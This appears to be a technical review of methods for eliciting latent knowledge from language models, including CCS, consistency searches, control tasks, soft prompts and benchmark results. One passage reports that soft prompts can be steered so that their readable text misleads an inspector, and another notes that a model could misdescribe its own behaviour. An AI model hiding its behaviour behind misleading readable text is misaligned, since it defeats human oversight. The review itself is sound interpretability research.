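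For the rule about questions that begin with "Is", a coordinate of the activation that records only the first word isn't enough. It has the same value for both completions of a question, so a probe that reads only this coordinate gives *p⁺ = p⁻*, and the original loss can't fall below 0.2. To get a low loss, the probe needs a coordinate that is high for "Is … Yes" and "Are … No" and low for the other two combinations of first and last word. This is the exclusive or (XOR) relation again, and the model has to compute it because a weighted sum can't.

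Some combinations of this kind are clearly useful to a model. If a text mentions that Alice thinks a film review is positive and later ends in "positive" or "negative", it helps the model to represent whether the last word agrees with Alice. A linear CCS probe can use that coordinate to recover Alice's opinion. A model has less obvious reason to combine the first word of a question with its answer, but experiments with planted words suggest that models represent some combinations that seem equally useless.

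A linear probe with enough weights can also express arbitrary classifications. With 600 questions in a single format, there are 1,200 activations. If each activation has 4,096 numbers, the probe has more weights than there are activations, and one can normally solve for weights that give the two completions of every question large scores of opposite sign, in any pattern. Subtracting the averages rules out only the patterns in which every question has the same answer. Burns and colleagues used about nine formats per dataset, which yields more activations than weights, so this solution isn't guaranteed in their setting.

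There is no reason to expect a pattern fitted in this way to hold for new questions, so the scores would stop being consistent on them. A low loss on new questions is therefore better evidence that the probe has found something the model represents, but it is not evidence that what the probe has found is truth.

### Why the search favors prominent features

In *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, Schouten and Bloem (2025) investigate which part of the CCS loss guides the search. They took five datasets on which CCS worked well and removed one term of the loss at a time. Average accuracy was between 81 and 100 per cent with only the confidence term, and between 60 and 70 per cent with only the consistency term. When they also blocked the ways in which a probe could score everything 0.5 on the training data, accuracy with the consistency term alone was still only between 58 and 74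 per cent. So the consistency term, which expresses the logical idea behind CCS, contributes less than the confidence term, which Burns and colleagues added to rule out a trivial solution.

Their explanation is that a probe is confident when activations lie far out along its direction, so the confidence term favors directions along which activations vary most. The two statements in a contrast pair differ mainly in their last word and their truth value, so truth is often one of these directions.

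The consistency term alone can be lower for a direction along which the completions barely differ. If the two completions of a question lie at 0.01 and 0.02 along one direction, the sigmoid gives them scores of about 0.50 each, and the consistency term is below 0.0001. If they lie at 3 and −2 along another direction, their scores are 0.95 and 0.12, and the consistency term is 0.005. The term is lower for the first direction, though only the second clearly separates the completions.

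Schouten and Bloem conclude that a search should look for relative consistency, where the sum of the two positions is small compared with the positions themselves. Standard linear algebra solves this form of the problem exactly, without a random starting point, and the solution performs about as well as CCS. It also shows when a dataset contains more than one feature that flips between the two completions, as they found on datasets where CCS was unreliable. But they, too, expect any yes-no feature to be consistent in this sense, so the improved search is better at finding such features but can't identify which of them is truth.

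A simpler method supports the same reading. Burns and colleagues also tried taking the difference between the two activations in each pair and finding the direction in which these differences vary most, known as the top principal component. This method doesn't mention consistency, but EleutherAI, a research group, points out that it rewards consistency anyway. If *A* and *B* are the positions of the two completions along a direction, then

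*Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)*

If *A* and *B* each have a variance of 1, their difference has a variance of 4 when they are exact opposites, 2 when they are uncorrelated and 0 when they are equal. Like CCS, the method therefore favors directions that vary a lot and flip between "Yes" and "No". Farquhar and colleagues found that the two methods agree on more questions than their accuracies alone would predict.

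### The same loss applied to a prefix

One could try to avoid probes altogether and search for a prefix under which the model's own answers are consistent. The probabilities of "Yes" and "No" after a single question won't do as *p⁺* and *p⁻*, because softmax already prevents them from adding up to more than 1. For "Is Sting a police officer?" they were 0.70 and 0.20, which gives a loss of only 0.05 for a wrong answer. A real test needs two separate questions, one about a claim and one about its negation. Let *P(s)* be the probability of "Yes" when the model has to judge statement *s*, as a share of the total for "Yes" and "No". The loss of a prefix is then the average over many claims of

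*(P(s) + P(not s) − 1)² + min(P(s), P(not s))²*

Gradient descent could minimize this loss over a soft prompt.

Recall Alice, who adds correctly, and Bob, who raises the first digit of every sum by one. Suppose different prefixes make the model answer as different characters, and consider the claim 22 + 59 = 91.

| Character | *P*(22 + 59 is 91) | *P*(22 + 59 is not 91) | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
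| Alice | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Bob | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Someone who never commits | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Someone who rejects every statement | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Someone who accepts every statement | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The loss rules out people who contradict themselves or won't commit to an answer, but it doesn't distinguish Bob from Alice. It also doesn't rule out an astrologer or a believer in a popular myth who is confident and consistent. A prefix might have to be unusually powerful to produce a wholly arbitrary set of answers, but probably not to produce a mistaken person's answers, because a model trained on human text has learned to continue the writing of many such people.

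This is an argument about what the loss permits, and it doesn't settle which prefix a search would reach. No published experiment appears to have minimized this loss over soft prompts. The closest work uses other kinds of agreement:

- *Prompt Consistency for Zero-Shot Task Generalization* (2022) trains without labels by drawing together a model's predictions for the same input under different prompts.
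- *Flip-Flop Consistency* (2025) takes a majority vote over several wordings of a question and trains the model toward the winning answer. Questions without a strict majority don't count.
- Zhang (2024), in *Unsupervised Prompt Learning with Few-shot Examples for Answering Objective Questions*, learns a text prompt. The model labels some questions itself, and the prompt has to produce consistent answers when these questions serve as in-context examples.
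- *Why Is Prompt Tuning for Vision-Language Models Robust to Noisy Labels?* (2023) trains prompt vectors for a model that classifies images, on machine-made labels that are partly wrong. The results were still better than without a trained prompt.

Bob would pass all the tests in the three text methods, because he gives the same answer no matter how the question is worded, and a list of his answers predicts his next one well.

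Internal coherence maximization (ICM) makes more use of that last property. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, logical consistency serves only to block degenerate solutions, such as giving every question the same label. ICM selects labels mostly by how well the model can predict each one from the others. A model can't predict arbitrary labels this way, so the method excludes nearly all the classifications in Farquhar and colleagues' theorems and keeps those that follow a pattern the model has learned.

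If the model has learned several patterns, a search for consistency selects the most predictable one. Suppose the model gives each correct label a probability of 0.90 on average when it sees the other correct labels, and gives each popular answer 0.95 when it sees the other popular answers. Over 100 questions, the popular answers score higher by 100 × log(0.95/0.90), or about 5.4. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) generalizes this by defining coherence as the joint probability of a model's answers across contexts, so the most coherent answers are those with the shortest description under the pretrained model. It proves that this kind of self-improvement succeeds when the pretrained model is a good approximation to the process that generated the data. For such a search to find the truth, the true answers must already be the ones with the shortest description under the pretrained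 model.

### How many truth-like features there are

If only a few features are consistent, a researcher could list them all and use other means to identify the one that represents truth. Collin Burns hoped this would work for CCS. He expects a highly capable language model to represent both whether a statement is true and whether a person would call it true, since both help to predict text. Representing what Bill Gates thinks of every statement would help little. A search could find one consistent feature, then another uncorrelated with it, and so on. Burns guesses that choosing among the candidates would take one to three bits of information, and thinks that even ten bits, or 1,024 candidates, would be manageable.

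Some of these bits might not require labels. On questions that only the model can answer, a feature for human opinion should be near 0.5, while a feature for the model's own view should be near 0 or 1. This would distinguish the two features when people know the limits of their knowledge, but not when they are confidently wrong.

Fabien Roger, another researcher who has tested CCS, replied that the number of truth-like features could be exponential. For example, a model could store each of *d* facts in its own coordinate, with 1 for the fact, −1 for its negation, and 0 in all the other coordinates. If each coordinate is given a weight of 1 or −1, the weighted sum is 1 or −1 for every fact and has the opposite sign for its negation, so scaling up the weights brings the CCS loss close to zero. There are 2*ᵈ* ways to choose the weights. Three facts give eight perfectly consistent directions,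 only one of which classifies all three facts as true. With 4,096 coordinates, the number of directions has more than 1,200 digits.

Roger doesn't think real models store facts this way, but they may well store groups of facts, such as those that Democrats believe and Republicans don't. If a model represents truth by combining several hundred such groups, every other way of combining them is consistent too.

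One objection to this count is that a model's parameters limit how many features it can compute. The number of parameters grows roughly with *d*² log *d*, which for *d* = 4,096 is on the order of a hundred million, far fewer than 2⁴⁰⁹⁶. Roger answered that he counts any direction with a low CCS loss as a feature, whether or not the model computes anything with it. The two counts are compatible, since a model with a few hundred features has an exponential number of directions that mix them. Roger's count is the relevant one for CCS, which searches over directions. The smaller count would matter for a method that could restrict its search to features the model uses.

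Roger also ran CCS repeatedly, requiring each new direction to be orthogonal to all the earlier ones. Average accuracy fell only slightly over 20 rounds. Burns asked how many of the 20 directions classify statements differently. If they all classify statements the same way, it doesn't matter which one a researcher uses.

Farquhar and colleagues disagree with Burns about what is useful to a model. They argue that representing the beliefs of different political groups, cultures, superstitions and famous people helps a model predict text from the internet. Five members of the team are more than 95 per cent confident that CCS won't be directly helpful in making AI systems safe, and about 70 per cent confident that the same is true of unsupervised consistency methods in general. They would change their minds if they saw evidence that a model encodes its own knowledge differently from the knowledge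 of those it simulates, or if there were an objective way to tell whether the model's own knowledge is among the features that a search has found.

Paul Christiano, a co-author of the report that introduced the Eliciting Latent Knowledge problem, thinks the main question is how simply a model represents truth, which the dispute about consistency misses. If truth is a single direction in the activations, reporting it is much simpler than working out what a person would say. An unsupervised search could then find it, but so could a probe trained on labels with a penalty on complexity. If the representation is complicated, both methods would have difficulty finding it. Christiano gives better than even odds that reporting the truth will remain simpler than working out what a person would say for some time after models surpass people. Burns gives a similar hypothesis a 75 to 80 per cent chance,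 counting cases where a suitable prompt or a change in training makes it true.

Christiano thinks a method without labels is best used as a check. Adding any available labels can only help the search, but if the search fails without them, the probe is probably overfitting.

### Adding properties from related concepts

If negation leaves too many candidates, a natural response is to add constraints. Hänni and the team that generalized CCS start from Ramsification, a method philosophers use to define the terms of a theory. One writes down everything the theory claims about its terms and lets the terms refer to whatever makes those claims true. The theory behind CCS has only two claims, one for each term in the CCS loss. Hänni proposes writing longer theories about several related concepts and searching a model for a set of features that fits them all.

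For truth, the obvious additions are rules of inference. If *A* is true and "if *A* then *B*" is true, then *B* must be true. With scores between 0 and 1, a researcher could penalize the product *t(A) · t(if A then B) · (1 − t(B))*. Scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2 break the rule and give a penalty of about 0.65. The researcher could also require the scores to obey the laws of probability, so that the probability of *A* equals the sum of the probabilities of "*A* and *B*" and "*A* and not *B*".

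The claims that Sting is a musician and that Sting is a police officer can be combined with "both are true" and "at least one is true". There are 16 ways to label these four statements true or false, but only four respect the meanings of "and" and "or". The exact inverse of the truth, which CCS can't distinguish from the truth, is not among the four. But each of the four corresponds to a possible combination of Sting's jobs, and logic alone can't determine which is correct. In general, *k* logically independent claims leave 2*ᵏ* consistent labellings, one for each possible combination of their truth values. The beliefs of a mistaken but consistent character also form one of these labellings.

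Relations between particular facts can narrow this down further. For example, adding zero to a number should leave it unchanged, whereas Bob's rule makes 20 + 0 equal 30. But the researcher has to know such relations in advance, and they are most common where people can already check the answers.

Hänni sees a similar problem with a proposal to find a model's preferences by searching for a feature that ranks gambles according to the standard axioms of rational choice. But ranking gambles by the expected value of any quantity satisfies those axioms.

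In practice, "suppose *A*; then *B*", "*A* and *B*" and "*A* implies *B*" can be hard to tell apart in ordinary English, and a model may not read them as a logician would. Hänni suggests using only carefully chosen sentences, such as combinations of claims that the height of a famous building lies in a certain range. A model's own beliefs may also be inconsistent. The DeepMind team notes that even approximate consistency with the laws of probability takes an enormous amount of computation, so a strict test could reject the feature it is meant to find. Hänni published the framework before the suggested experiments had been run.

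EleutherAI tested one extra property, paraphrase invariance, which requires a probe to give similar scores to different wordings of the same statement. They combined it with negation consistency, high variance and labels, and varied the weight of each. They used Mallen and colleagues' test, which trains probes on easy questions under Alice's name and evaluates them on hard ones under Bob's. Averaged over all layers, the best combinations reached an AUROC of 0.648. A probe that used the difference between the average true and the average false activation reached 0.63, and the principal-component method reached 0.611. Paraphrase invariance may have helped slightly, and the best combinations gave no weight to negation consistency.

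## Control experiments on whether a method extracts knowledge or learns the task

A readout fitted to labels can learn from the labels as well as from the model. Testing it on new questions shows whether it has only memorized the training answers, but it may still have learned a pattern that the new questions share. If 70 per cent of the training questions about people's jobs have the answer "no", a readout that always returns "no" will be right on about 70 per cent of similar new questions, whatever the model represents about those people. Researchers use two kinds of control experiment to estimate how much of a method's accuracy comes from the labels. One replaces the labels with arbitrary ones, and the other replaces the model's trained weights with random ones.

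### Arbitrary labels

Control tasks, which use arbitrary labels, come from research on grammar. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) studied probes for parts of speech in ELMo, a language model built from recurrent networks instead of a transformer. An accurate probe might be reading a word's part of speech from the activation, or it might only be recognizing the word, having learned from the training labels that "dog" is usually a noun.

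To test whether a probe extracts knowledge or learns the task, Hewitt and Liang assigned each distinct word one of 45 tags at random and kept that tag in every sentence, so "dog" might always be tagged as a preposition. ELMo can't have learned these tags from text, so the probe has to memorize them word by word. It can still succeed on new sentences because the same words recur. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones.

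| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Real tags (%) | Arbitrary tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Network with one hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Linear, limited to rank 10 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| Network with 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The network is only 0.1 points better than the linear probe on real tags but 21.6 points better on arbitrary ones, so its small advantage on real tags may come from a greater ability to memorize. The linear probe also memorized most of the arbitrary tags, so using a simple probe only partly guards against memorization. Limiting either probe to ten intermediate numbers reduced memorization and barely lowered accuracy on real tags. Dropout, then the most popular way to restrain a probe, did not help consistently.

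Comparing layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also change which one looks best. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 against 96.6 per cent), but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that words are easier to identify from the first layer, which helps with tagging even if that layer represents grammar less well.

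Which arbitrary labels to use in a control depends on the shortcut a researcher suspects. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) fits probes that predict which activations from a model's written reasoning will recover an answer when patched into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. One of the paper's controls shuffles the real labels among activations at the same position, which preserves each position's success rate but breaks every other connection between activations and labels. All 50 probes in the main analysis had a higher AUROC than their shuffled counterparts. The average margin was about 0.26 with Qwen 2.5 7B and 0.28 with Llama 3.1 8B. A similar control for a truth probe could give all claims about Sting one arbitrary label, all claims about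 another person a different one, and so on, to measure how well the probe can learn labels by subject.

When selectivity is low, we cannot tell whether the probe relied on spurious features, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research. Low selectivity doesn't prove that the information is missing.

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, reject the distinction between extracting a property and learning the task. They use probes to estimate mutual information, which is how much an activation reduces uncertainty about the label. A more accurate probe gives a closer estimate, so they recommend the best available probe, however complex. As a baseline, they probe a function of the activation that keeps only some of its information, such as the word's identity. BERT, a transformer trained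 to fill in missing words, gave higher estimates for parts of speech than this kind of baseline in only five of eleven languages.

As they point out, their definition implies that activations can't contain more information about a label than the sentence does, because the model computes the activations from the sentence. By this measure, the words "Sting is a musician" are as informative about whether the claim is true as any activation, although nobody could read the answer off the words without knowing about Sting. A test for latent knowledge should therefore consider how easily a readout can get the answer. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) measures this as the number of bits needed to send the labels to someone who already has the activations. Memorizing many arbitrary labels makes the message longer. Unlike selectivity, this measure doesn't require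 researchers to tune the probe's settings first.

### Random weights

A randomized model has the same architecture as the trained one but has learned nothing from text. Any correct answers a readout gets from it must come from the readout's training labels and from information about the input that remains in the activations.

Traces of word identity can be enough for a probe to reach high accuracy. Hewitt and Liang kept ELMo's trained word vectors but randomized the layers that combine them across a sentence. A linear probe reached 96.3 per cent on parts of speech with the random layers, compared with 96.6 per cent on ELMo's trained second layer. Selectivity differed more, at 20.6 with the random layers and 31.4 with the trained one, which suggests that the probe relied more on word identity when the layers were random. Accuracy alone would make the trained layer seem to have learned almost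 nothing about grammar from context.

*Probing via Prompting* applied both controls in an early comparison of probes and attention prefixes. It tested the smallest GPT-2 (12 layers, 117 million parameters) on five linguistic tasks. Four were labelling tasks, covering parts of speech, types of phrase, named entities and the roles that phrases play relative to a verb. The fifth was deciding whether two expressions refer to the same thing.

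To test the prefix, the researchers gave GPT-2 the sentence, followed by the word or phrase in question, and had it predict the label as the next token. The labels were new tokens with random embeddings that stayed fixed during training. The prefix had 200 positions for the three tasks about one phrase and 20 for the two tasks about a pair of phrases. The linear probe used the last layer, and a second probe, a small neural network, used a learned mixture of all 12 layers.

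| Task | Prefix, trained GPT-2 (%) | Linear probe, trained GPT-2 (%) | Prefix, random GPT-2 (%) | Linear probe, random GPT-2 (%) | Most common label (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | 94.28 | 89.56 | 13.14 | 38.84 | 12.58 |
| Phrase types | 86.66 | 71.32 | 35.98 | 42.67 | 35.66 |
| Named entities | 93.81 | 87.81 | 15.91 | 29.81 | 15.91 |
| Roles | 85.46 | 77.43 | 33.36 | 47.99 | 33.36 |
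| Same reference | 90.54 | 81.21 | 78.33 | 78.33 | 78.33 |

With the trained model, the prefix was more accurate than the linear probe on every task. It also beat the neural network, though by only 0.27 points on parts of speech. With random weights, it did little more than predict the most common label. By this control, the prefix is the better extractor, because it is more accurate on a trained model and less accurate on an untrained one.

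The researchers then gave each distinct word an arbitrary part of speech, following Hewitt and Liang, and the ranking reversed.

| Method | Arbitrary tags, trained GPT-2 (%) | Selectivity, trained GPT-2 | Arbitrary tags, random GPT-2 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefix | 74.48 | 19.80 | 7.66 |
| Neural network probe | 69.58 | 24.43 | 45.71 |
| Linear probe | 48.75 | 40.81 | 35.76 |

### Why the two controls disagree

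A probe reads the activation directly. Even random layers give different words different activations, so a probe can learn which tag goes with which word. This would explain why the linear probe did almost as well on arbitrary tags (35.76 per cent) as on real ones (38.84 per cent) when GPT-2's weights were random. A prefix can influence the answer only through the model's attention and later layers, which do nothing useful when the weights are random. Trained GPT-2 can recognize words and use context to predict what follows, and a prefix can draw on these abilities to produce arbitrary tags.

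*Probing via Prompting* draws a similar conclusion. Control tasks assume that accuracy on arbitrary labels comes from the probe alone, since no model could have learned those labels. But the same prefix method's accuracy fell from 74.48 to 7.66 per cent with random model weights, so it also depended on the model. The paper suggests that a prefix acts like an adapter, a small trained module inside a network, which can steer a working model but struggles with the noise of a random one. It leaves the question open. The prefix can't simply be less expressive than the probes, since it would then have done worse on the trained model too.

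The result on arbitrary labels is more worrying for extracting latent knowledge, because researchers always apply the method to a trained model. Petrov and colleagues' toy experiments suggested that a prefix can only elicit or combine skills from pretraining. GPT-2 learned to recognize words in pretraining, but the arbitrary tags came from the prefix's training set. A prefix can therefore use a model's existing skills to produce answers that the model never had.

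The comparison doesn't show how much of this is due to the prefix's size. The prefix stores about 3.7 million numbers (200 positions in each of 12 layers, with a key and a value of 768 numbers each). That is about 100 times as many as the roughly 37,000 weights in a linear probe for this dataset's 48 parts of speech. A shorter prefix might have memorized less.

The paper also tested whether GPT-2 uses the information. For each task, the researchers identified the 96 of GPT-2's 144 attention heads that mattered most to the prefix's accuracy, then removed them and measured the loss on ordinary text. Removing 96 random heads raised the loss by 3.52. Removing the heads for named entities raised it by 4.22, but removing those for parts of speech, the task with the highest accuracy, raised it by only 3.79. So high accuracy doesn't mean that a property is especially important to the model's predictions.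 The test is imprecise, though, because the removed heads may also have carried other information.

### Prompts that find facts and prompts that learn them

The same problem arose when researchers searched for prompts that retrieve facts. LAMA, a 2019 benchmark, tests BERT with handwritten sentences such as "Dante was born in ___". BERT-base filled in 31.1 per cent of the blanks correctly. This score seemed to be a lower bound on BERT's knowledge, because better wording might retrieve more. AutoPrompt, from 2020, searched for sequences of words that raised accuracy on a separate set of facts of the same kind, and the prompts it found reached about 43 per cent on LAMA.

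Qin and Eisner (2021), in *Learning How to Ask*, replaced the words with soft prompts and reached 50.7 per cent by combining several of them. Soft prompts that started from random vectors did nearly as well, at 48.1 per cent. Qin and Eisner concluded that earlier work had underestimated the factual knowledge in language models. In a harder test, where the training and test sets shared no answers, soft prompts still helped somewhat.

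Zhong, Friedman and Chen (2021), in *Factual Probing Is [MASK]*, asked whether such prompts were retrieving facts or learning to guess them. Guessing is possible because the facts in the training data follow patterns. For example, the answer to 72 per cent of the training questions about continents is "Antarctica", and an organization with "football" in its name is probably a member of FIFA. A simple classifier that used only the words in the subject's name, with no language model, got 24.6 per cent of LAMA right.

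Their own soft prompts reached 48.6 per cent on BERT. On a version of BERT with random weights, they got about 20 per cent right on a slightly smaller test set, almost entirely by giving the most common answer. AutoPrompt got 0 per cent on the random model, but on the trained BERT it found prompts for six relations that produced the most common training answer more than 95 per cent of the time. One of them puts "explorers voting municipal → consecrated" after a person's name, and BERT then gives "bishop" as the position held by every person in the test. As with GPT-2, testing on the random model understated what a prompt could learn on the trained one.

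Although a short text prompt can't store a thousand labels, even a small change to its wording can make a model favour the most common one. With the handwritten prompt "has the position of", BERT answered "bishop" 9.5 per cent of the time. Adding the word "a" raised this to 50.9 per cent, although only 27.3 per cent of the people were bishops.

Zhong and colleagues then split LAMA into easy and hard facts. A fact was easy if at least one of three models fitted only to the training data could predict it, and hard if none of them could.

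| Prompt | All facts (%) | Easy facts (%) | Hard facts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten | 31.1 | 41.5 | 24.3 |
| AutoPrompt | 42.2 | 68.2 | 26.7 |
| Soft prompt | 48.6 | 75.6 | 33.0 |

AutoPrompt's advantage over handwritten prompts falls from 11.1 points on all facts to 2.4 on hard ones. The soft prompt's advantage falls from 17.5 points to 8.7, so it seems both to learn more from the training data and to retrieve more from BERT. It also makes new mistakes, such as placing the Welsh mountain Snowdon in Antarctica. The division between easy and hard facts is only approximate, because BERT may store many of the easy ones and a better classifier might predict some of the hard ones.

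*Give Me the Facts!* (2023), a survey of this research, suggests that searched prompts may also do better because they resemble the model's training text. A gain of this kind would be real retrieval. The survey recommends considering both the pretraining text and the distribution of answers when evaluating prompts.

### Examples in place of a worded prompt

Wu, Khan and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reliable Latent Knowledge Estimation in LLMs*, give the model only examples, so they don't have to search for a prompt. To test for Einstein's year of birth, they might write "Feynman 1918 Heisenberg 1901 Einstein" and see whether the model continues with 1879. This removes hints in the wording. A prompt that ends in "is elected", for instance, makes "president" more likely than "professor" even without any knowledge of the person.

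The model has to work out the question from the examples, so it needs many, and Wu and colleagues use 50. Across four models and 12 relations, the share of facts the models produced correctly was 0.61 with these examples, 0.45 with handwritten prompts and 0.32 with prompts mined from text. Some of this gain came from showing the model the expected form of the answer. When the models only had to rank the right answer above 99 others from the same relation, the scores were 0.78 with examples, 0.71 with handwritten prompts and 0.50 with mined prompts.

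The researchers also changed 40 examples in a list of 200 Nobel laureates and their years of birth. Replacing 40 laureates with invented people barely affected the probabilities that Mistral-7B gave to the other laureates' correct years, but giving 40 real laureates the wrong years lowered those probabilities sharply. A researcher who can't check the labels on hard questions therefore risks distorting the readout with wrong labels, even though no training takes place.

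The method has no trained vectors that could store answers, but the examples can still reveal which answers are common. If a model continues "France Paris; Spain Madrid; Germany" with "Berlin", Wu and colleagues conclude that it knows Berlin is to Germany as Paris is to France. The model may not know that this relation is called "capital", and a prompt that uses the word tests a different kind of knowledge.

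They applied the method to 49 open models and found that those fine-tuned to follow instructions nearly always scored lower than the originals. They interpret this to mean that fine-tuning reduces how much knowledge can be extracted, but the facts may be either gone or only harder to reach.

### Measuring how much prompting a behaviour needs

Nordby's count of the soft-prompt vectors that a behaviour requires addresses the same worry, because it limits how much the prompt can add. If *L(n)* is the model's loss on a task with the best soft prompt of *n* vectors, and *T* is the loss that counts as success, the distance to the behaviour is

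*C = the smallest n for which L(n) ≤ T*

Where there is no natural threshold, Nordby looks for the length at which further vectors stop helping.

One experiment tested whether a soft prompt could undo fine-tuning. The chat version of TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model, had a loss of 2.334 on ordinary web text, compared with 2.310 for the original model. Four soft-prompt vectors lowered the chat version's loss to 2.307. With 64 vectors, its loss was 2.294, compared with 2.285 for the original with a prompt of the same length. A few vectors were therefore enough to restore ordinary text prediction, although the chat model still tended to write dialogues.

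Chess was much harder to elicit with a soft prompt. A model with 160 million parameters had a loss of 2.40 on game records without a soft prompt, 1.01 with a prompt of 64 vectors, and 0.91 with 1,024. Even with 1,024 vectors, the model struggled to produce legal moves. Nordby suggests that the prompt reused parts of the model's mechanisms to imitate features such as the format of a move. A low loss can therefore make a model look more skilled than it is. Running the same search on a randomized model would show how much of the improvement depends on pretraining.

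The measured distance also depends on how well the search works. On a grid pathfinding task, a prompt of 64 vectors gave a slightly higher loss than one of 16 in a model with 410 million parameters (0.588 against 0.544), even though a longer prompt should be able to do at least as well. Nordby had limited computing power and stopped most runs before they converged, so the distances are rough estimates.

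### Reading a soft prompt

Researchers can turn a soft prompt into text by replacing each vector with the word whose embedding is closest to it. *Prompt Waywardness* (Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues, 2021) showed that this text can be almost anything, so reading it is not a reliable way to check whether the prompt elicits the truth or the most common answer.

They trained soft prompts for GPT-2 Large on two goals at once, by minimizing

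*task loss + γ × distance from a chosen text*

The number *γ* sets how strongly the search pulls the vectors toward the embeddings of the chosen text. Khashabi and colleagues used five classification tasks and 62 texts, made up of 32 instructions for other tasks and 30 random sentences. On average, accuracy was less than 2 per cent lower than with an unrestricted soft prompt, and the words nearest to the vectors matched the chosen text with an overlap score of about 94 per cent. On film reviews, accuracy fell from 92.4 to 91.9 per cent. A soft prompt that classifies reviews correctly could therefore read as an instruction to flip their sentiment.

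This is possible because many different vectors have the same nearest word. The search can move a vector among them without changing the readable text, but the model receives the exact numbers and may respond very differently. The effect was stronger in larger models and with longer prompts. With only four vectors, it was hard to match the chosen text and keep the accuracy. The researchers deliberately steered these prompts toward misleading text, but the results show that a soft prompt whose nearest words are "answer truthfully" does not necessarily make a model do so.

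Ramati, Gottesman and Geva (2025), in *Eliciting Textual Descriptions from Representations of Continuous Prompts*, have the model describe the soft prompt instead. Their method, InSPEcT, has three steps:

1. Run the model on the soft prompt and record the activations at one layer.
2. Write a second prompt that lists descriptions of several other tasks and ends with a row of placeholder tokens.
3. Run the model on the second prompt, replace the placeholders' activations with the recorded ones, and let the model continue the text.

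If the model has processed the soft prompt as a task, it should continue with a description of that task. For a soft prompt trained to classify film reviews, LLaMA2-7B-Chat produced "Identify the sentiment of a text: positive or negative". Longer soft prompts and more accurate ones generally gave better descriptions. Some descriptions were unclear, especially early in training.

Ramati and colleagues also used the method to look for shortcuts. They trained ten soft prompts for the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, using a dataset in which certain words are misleadingly associated with certain answers. They then asked the model which features the soft prompt used. When one of these words appeared in the reply, the model tended to overpredict the associated answer on examples containing that word. When none appeared, the model showed no such bias on average. This is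 a correlation, and they have not tested whether editing a description and turning it back into a soft prompt would change the predictions. The descriptions also come from the model under study, so they would be weaker evidence about a model that might misdescribe its own behavior.

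## Benchmark experiments on accuracy without labels

Consistency alone can't identify the truth, but a search for consistent answers may still find it in practice. Researchers test this on labeled datasets. They hide the labels from the method, use it to sort the questions into true and false, and count how many it gets right.

### CCS on ten datasets

In 2022, Burns and colleagues tested CCS on six language models and ten datasets, and their results drew attention to this approach. The datasets covered the sentiment of reviews, the topics of articles, story endings, common sense, factual questions and whether one sentence follows from another. Most contributed 1,000 examples, with equal numbers of each answer. They trained CCS on 60 per cent of the examples, without labels, and tested it on the rest.

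For comparison, Burns and colleagues recorded the models' zero-shot answers. Models often give one answer more than the other whatever the question, so the researchers also calibrated these answers by moving the cutoff until each answer came up half the time. This raised average accuracy from 62.8 to 67.2 per cent. They used a probe trained on the correct labels as an upper bound.

| Model | Calibrated zero-shot (%) | CCS (%) | Supervised probe (%) |
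|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 64.3 | 62.1 | 79.8 |
| DeBERTa | 76.3 | 78.5 | 86.1 |
| GPT-J | 56.0 | 61.7 | 78.1 |
| T5 | 58.8 | 71.5 | 84.6 |
| UnifiedQA | 80.4 | 82.1 | 89.8 |
| Average of these five | 67.2 | 71.2 | 83.7 |
| T0 | 90.5 | 77.6 | 90.5 |

CCS beat the calibrated answers by 4 percentage points on average. This average leaves out T0 because its developers had trained it on nine of the ten datasets. Most of the gain came from T5, and without T5 the average falls below 2 points. The accuracy of CCS also varied less with the wording of the prompt, with a standard deviation of 3.2 points compared with 6.1 for the calibrated answers.

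Burns and colleagues also applied a CCS probe fitted on Amazon product reviews to other datasets. It averaged 71.8 per cent accuracy, slightly more than probes fitted on each dataset separately. The probe therefore relied on something that product reviews share with quite different tasks.

Paul Christiano read the results as showing that CCS closed about half the gap in accuracy between the zero-shot answers and the supervised probe. Going by the averages, it closed 40 per cent of the gap from the uncalibrated answers and 24 per cent of the gap from the calibrated ones. Christiano found either outcome hard to interpret. The supervised probe probably also learns from its labels what the task is, so part of the gap may have nothing to do with latent knowledge. If the probe only reported the model's honest answers, closing just half the gap would count against CCS. He also thought it unsurprising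 that activations contain a feature close to what the model is about to answer, so beating the zero-shot answers would be more informative than matching them.

### Simpler explanations for the accuracy

Burns and colleagues used the test labels to decide which end of each probe meant "true", so CCS could never score below 50 per cent. They did not adjust the zero-shot answers in this way. On 400 test questions, the adjustment adds only about 2 points to the accuracy of a probe that guesses each answer independently. It adds much more if the probe's errors are correlated. For example, a direction that gets 30 per cent of the answers right is scored at 70 per cent.

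Fabien Roger tested untrained probes that pointed in random directions, using only datasets on which a supervised probe reached at least 90 per cent accuracy. The random probes' accuracy was very high, though CCS did better than lucky random directions would. Roger recommends comparing CCS with random probes instead of with 50 per cent accuracy.

He also found that the CCS loss on test questions was sometimes above 0.2, the loss of a probe that scores everything 0.4. Probes with losses this high often gave both completions of a new question a high score, or both a low one, but still ranked the right one higher. Their accuracy can't come from having found a feature that is consistent on new questions.

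Other methods that use contrast pairs were almost as accurate as CCS, which averaged 71.2 per cent. The top principal component of the differences within pairs averaged 70.1 per cent, and a search for a direction along which the differences form two clusters averaged 70.2. These methods and Schouten and Bloem's exact solution all use contrast pairs, as CCS does, so the pairs probably explain most of the result.

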